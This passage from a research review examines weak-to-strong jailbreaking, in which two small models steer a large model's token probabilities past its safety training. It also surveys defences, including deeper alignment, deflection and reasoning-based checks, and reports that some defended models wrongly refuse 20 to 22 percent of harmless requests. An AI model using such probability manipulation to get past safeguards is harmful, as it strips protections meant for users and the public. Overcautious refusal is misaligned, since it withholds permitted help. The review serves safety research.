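| 70B, weak-to-strong | 3.90 | 4.30 |

The attacked 70B model scored almost no higher than the attacked 13B model, although it is more than five times the size and knows a good deal more. If the larger model's knowledge were driving these scores, the 70B model should have scored clearly higher.

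The attack also beat direct fine-tuning at 13B, with a success rate of 99.4% against 93.7% on AdvBench. Its harm scores were higher in five of six comparisons across Llama, Vicuna and Baichuan, the exception being Vicuna on AdvBench. This is surprising because the method only approximates a fine-tuned large model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the amplification factor, α, is responsible, and found that harm scores rose with it at both 13B and 70B.

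If they are right, some of the attack's lead over the small unsafe model also comes from amplification. The directly fine-tuned 13B model has the same pre-training as the attacked model, yet on MaliciousInstruct it scored only 0.33 above the small unsafe model, compared with 1.15 for the attacked model. On AdvBench the fine-tuned model achieved most of the attack's gain, so the split between size and amplification seems to depend on the questions. A control could separate the two effects by applying the rule with the small safe model as its own target. At α = 1 this reproduces the small unsafe model exactly, so any increase at α = 1.5 would come from amplification alone.

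Zhao and colleagues made this comparison only at 13B and with a single fine-tuning recipe, and a better recipe might close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues also examined the text of the replies. Text-similarity scores can show whether an attacked model is copying the small unsafe model, but two answers can contain the same information in different words. In the paper's example of increased harm, GPT-4 gave the small unsafe model's reply about tax fraud a 4 and the attacked 70B model's reply a 5. They describe the second reply as more detailed and explicit. In the printed passages, though, both replies go no further than false returns and unreported income, and several sentences of the 70B reply are about how the tax authority responds. A one-point difference on the GPT-4 scale, which is more than the average gain from 7B to 70B, can therefore correspond to a small difference in practical help.

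The ratings also don't show whether the answers are correct, since a confident, detailed reply can score highly and still be wrong. Answers to mathematics problems can be checked, and *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) includes weak-to-strong jailbreaking in a test that uses such problems.

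## Later tests on newer models and attempts at defence

### Training a model away from harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues tested one defence against their own attack. They used gradient ascent, which runs fine-tuning in reverse, to make harmful answers less likely. They trained Llama-2-13B-Chat this way for 100 steps, using 200 pairs of harmful requests and answers, and then ran four attacks against the retrained model.

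The defence lowered the success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking by only 5 to 10 percentage points from about 99%, so the defended model still answered roughly nine in ten requests. The drop was larger, 20 to 40 points, for attacks that try many sampling settings. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 20% without naming an attack, and a reader would naturally assume it refers to weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

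The defence slightly reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt and from 35.03% to 34.95% with three. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Zhao and colleagues report "only 0.04 accuracy drop" but don't give the scale. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is four percentage points, which is not negligible compared with a safety gain of 5 to 10 points.

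The combination rule may explain why the gain was so small. In the earlier worked example, the two small models multiply the target's odds of complying by 361 at α = 1 and by nearly 7,000 at α = 1.5. Retraining the target does not change those factors. For the attack to fail at the opening token, retraining would have to cut the target's odds of complying by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and 100 steps probably cut them by much less.

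### Refusals that start in the middle of an answer

In June 2024 Qi and colleagues gave the underlying weakness its usual name, shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. They found this pattern in both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They credit Zhao and colleagues with noting a similar token-by-token effect and using it in an attack.

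They also showed that a model needs to learn very little to look safe. The pre-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has learned only to open with an apology would therefore pass most ordinary safety tests. Standard training does little to teach it more, because people who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

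As a remedy, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The resulting text is incoherent, but it teaches the model to stop partway. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, and its win rate on a benchmark of general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

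| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Prefilling means forcing the opening of a reply. All the attacks in the table work by getting a harmful reply started, after which the model continues without further interference. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which Qi and colleagues did not test, can also suppress a later refusal, as long as the small safe model would refuse at the same point. A small safe model with the same deeper training as the target probably would, but if its alignment were only shallow, it might not, and then the ratio would stay near 1 and the target's refusal could survive. Deeper training of the target could therefore help a lot or a little against this attack,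 depending on how the developer trains the smaller models in the same family.

Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the improved model, though in several cases less well than on the original. To protect against it, Qi and colleagues designed a separate training objective that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the aligned model. With this objective, fine-tuning on harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose the objective on its customers. It doesn't prevent weak-to-strong jailbreaking, however, because that attack begins with private fine-tuning, and someone who has downloaded a 7B model can ignore the objective.

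### Why alignment stays shallow

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, which Bochen Lyu and colleagues posted in June 2026, traces the problem to the way language models continue text. Once a refusal has begun, even a pre-trained model can predict most of the rest. Because training changes a model's weights in proportion to its prediction errors, nearly all of the change comes from errors on the opening tokens.

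The mathematical version assumes that after some point the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. The effect of training on predictions at that point is then at most a constant times √(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 14% of the constant. But when Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off nearer to 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals the whole constant, so it no longer shows that the effect is small. They acknowledge that the data support only a weaker form of the assumption. The direction of the effect is plausible and matches what Qi and colleagues saw, but the theorem does not prove it for real models.

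The same reasoning implies that a model might be diverted at any point in its reply. Lyu and colleagues let a model begin a refusal, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer partway through, and had it continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both then produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. Qi and colleagues' method of deepening alignment helped against this attack, but less than it did against prefilling. With 25 inserted tokens, the attack succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a prefilled opening of the same length.

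Lyu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from such insertions, choosing the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This reduced the 18.4% to 2.7% and GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%. It also helped against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, three attacks that rewrite the prompt automatically, though these had rarely worked on this model before the training.

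### A defence aimed at altered probabilities

An attacker who can change the probabilities at every token can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one. For this reason, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, train a model to answer a harmful request with something harmless on the same subject instead of refusing. Asked how to steal from a museum, for example, the model describes how museums protect their collections. The reply sounds cooperative and contains no refusal for an attack to suppress.

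They tested this on AdvBench against a single attack, which forces a compliant opening and makes refusal phrases less likely throughout the reply. A Gemini model judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | No added defence | Qi and colleagues' method | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

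The drop from 92.6% to 59.4% suggests that deeper alignment gives only partial protection when an attacker interferes with later tokens as well as the first ones, as weak-to-strong jailbreaking does. The same method was far more effective against prefilling alone, which it stopped almost entirely.

The deflection results are better, but the test was favourable because Rachidy and colleagues trained each model on replies that start with one of 34 compliant phrases, and the attack forces a similar one. The method also depended heavily on the training objective. With a more common objective on the same data, the attack's success rate on Llama-3.2-3B was 72.6% instead of 8.5%.

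Weak-to-strong jailbreaking would be a harder test because it raises the probability of any token to which the small unsafe model gives a higher probability than the small safe one does, rather than suppressing a fixed list of phrases. Partway through a deflected answer, those tokens could include words that turn a description of museum security back into advice for thieves. It is not known whether this would happen often enough to matter.

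### Models that assess a request before they answer

Two papers from late 2026 move the safety decision into text that the model writes before its reply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning, keeping the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and making the two agree. On harmful requests, the trained models' predictions stayed far from the original model's across the reply, which is the reverse of the shallow pattern. On general questions, they stayed close. However, KL divergence measures how much predictions differ, not how safe they are, and a model that has learned to write a long safety assessment will differ from one that hasn't for as long as the assessment lasts.

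Sun and colleagues tested their models on prompts that other language models had rewritten to be more persuasive or deceptive. For a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe replies rose from 49% to 100% on prompts rewritten by PAIR, and from 53% to 98% on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. However, even after training meant to prevent needless refusals, the model refused 22% of harmless requests on average, compared with 5% for the original.

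Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, have the model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and the difference faded during the reply. So the change extends further into the output than in Llama 2, but the reply is no more deeply aligned than before, because it follows from the decision made just before it.

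Ma and colleagues tested this defence on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60% to between 90% and 93%, depending on how they rewarded the decision. On conversations written by human testers, the share reached only 59% to 71%, and wrongful refusals on one test of harmless prompts doubled to about 20%. They also found that overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, which is good evidence that the decision controls the reply. This also means that the defence suits a hosted model much better than one whose token probabilities an attacker can alter.

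### The 2024 attack on a newer reasoning model

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (February 2026), by Yuxuan Lu, Yongkang Guo and Yuqing Kong of Peking University, reports a direct test of weak-to-strong jailbreaking on newer models. One target was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's safety training includes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

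The 2024 attack succeeded less than 30% of the time against gpt-oss-120b on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from StrongREJECT, far below the rates of over 95% that Zhao and colleagues reported for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Lu, Guo and Kong used different requests and scored the responses with a trained classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases, which may explain part of the gap. A modified rule in their paper did considerably better, so the result is not evidence that gpt-oss-120b can withstand this type of attack in general.

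### When the combination rule is optimal

Lu, Guo and Kong also give the rule a theoretical basis, which the 2024 paper did not provide. They treat the aligned model as a forecaster trying to predict the token the model would have produced before safety training, and alignment as a systematic error in its forecasts. The attacker can estimate this error from the two small models and remove it from the large model's predictions. They present this as a way to analyse the attack, not as an account of what alignment is.

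The analysis assumes that the small unsafe model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a token a probability of 30%, that token is the pre-alignment outcome 30% of the time. It also assumes that, across all the cases in which the small unsafe model makes a given prediction, the target's probabilities average out to the small safe model's.

They measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct token. For the 2024 rule with α = 1, the result is:

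average loss of target − average loss of combination ≥ average KL divergence of small unsafe from small safe

For each token, the rule changes the target's log-probability by log(small unsafe ÷ small safe) − log(total), where the total is the sum that rescales the probabilities. Under the calibration assumption, the average of log(small unsafe ÷ small safe) over the correct tokens is the KL divergence. Under the other assumption, the total averages 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so log(total) averages zero or less, and subtracting it can't bring the average gain below the KL divergence.

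No other rule can guarantee a larger gain. If the target's predictions were identical to the small safe model's, the large model would add no information, and no method could gain more than the KL divergence. The rule is "optimal" in that it has the best worst-case guarantee, but another rule could still do better on a particular model.

The guaranteed gain is largest where the small models disagree most, which fits the finding that the opening tokens matter most. But the theorem's assumptions are much stronger than an attacker could check. A 7B model fine-tuned on harmful answers is unlikely to be calibrated to what a 70B model would have written before its safety training. Lu, Guo and Kong call the assumptions idealised and prove a weaker version in which the guarantee shrinks as the small models' errors grow. The theorem also covers only α = 1, while Zhao and colleagues used 1.5 for their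 main results. It concerns closeness to the pre-alignment predictions, not harmfulness or accuracy.

### Does the attack recover the large model's ability?

To test accuracy, Lu, Guo and Kong used a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics problems. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B served as the small unsafe model, and an 8B model with the same refusal training served as the small safe one. They gave the models 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 from each of three difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the version they treat as the 2024 attack, they applied the formula only to the first 40 tokens, with α set to 1, 1.5 or 2. They also tested applying it to the whole reply, with α set to 1.

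| Share of all problems answered correctly | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | MATH level 3 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 8B helper alone | 85% | 61% | 37% | 10% |
| Attacked 70B, first 40 tokens | 81–86% | 69–72% | 46–51% | 11–15% |
| Attacked 70B, whole reply | 86% | 73% | 56% | 26% |
| Unrestricted 70B | not listed | 70% | 52% | 22% |

The level 3 problems give the clearest support for the claim that the attack recovers the large model's ability. The helper got 37% right, the attacked model 46% to 51%, and the unrestricted model 52%. GSM8K is too easy to test the claim, because the helper alone did about as well as the attacked model. At level 5, the 40-token version was barely better than the helper, but the whole-reply version matched the unrestricted model. With 300 problems per level, differences of four or five points could easily be due to chance, so the whole-reply version's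 apparent lead over the unrestricted model is probably not meaningful.

The paper's summary measure is the jailbreak tax, the fraction of accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. It counts only the problems that the attacked model answered, so it can understate the loss. At level 3 with α = 1, the attacked model answered 80% of the problems and got 51% of the full set right. That is 64% of those it answered, which gives a tax of minus 23%. As Lu, Guo and Kong explain, this happened because the model refused or failed to finish more of the hard problems, which were then excluded from the calculation, and not because the attack made it better at mathematics.

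This is better evidence than the harm ratings in the 2024 paper, but the conditions favoured the attack. The helper was an intact, capable model that needed no harmful fine-tuning, and the two aligned models had learned the same narrow refusal. A developer's safety training is broader, and removing it may damage a small model's knowledge in ways this experiment could not detect.

### How later researchers classify the attack

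Lu, Guo and Kong class weak-to-strong jailbreaking as a white-box attack that acts while a model is generating text. They describe this group of attacks as typically the most lightweight, and use weak-to-strong jailbreaking as the baseline for their own work. Rachidy and colleagues use "logit manipulation" as a general term for attacks that alter token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues, in the ICML version of their paper, suggest that their method is "an automated variant of the prefilling attack".

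How the attack is classified affects which defences look promising. If it were only a kind of prefilling, training a model to recover from a harmful opening should stop most of it. The mathematics test suggests that later tokens matter too. At α = 1, the attacked model gave a final answer to 80% of level 3 problems when the rule stopped after 40 tokens, and to 96% when it continued to the end. At level 5 the figures were 66% and 84%. Some of the missing answers were unfinished rather than refused, but the gap fits the earlier suggestion that the attack outperforms a forced opening because the small models keep countering refusals after the reply has begun.
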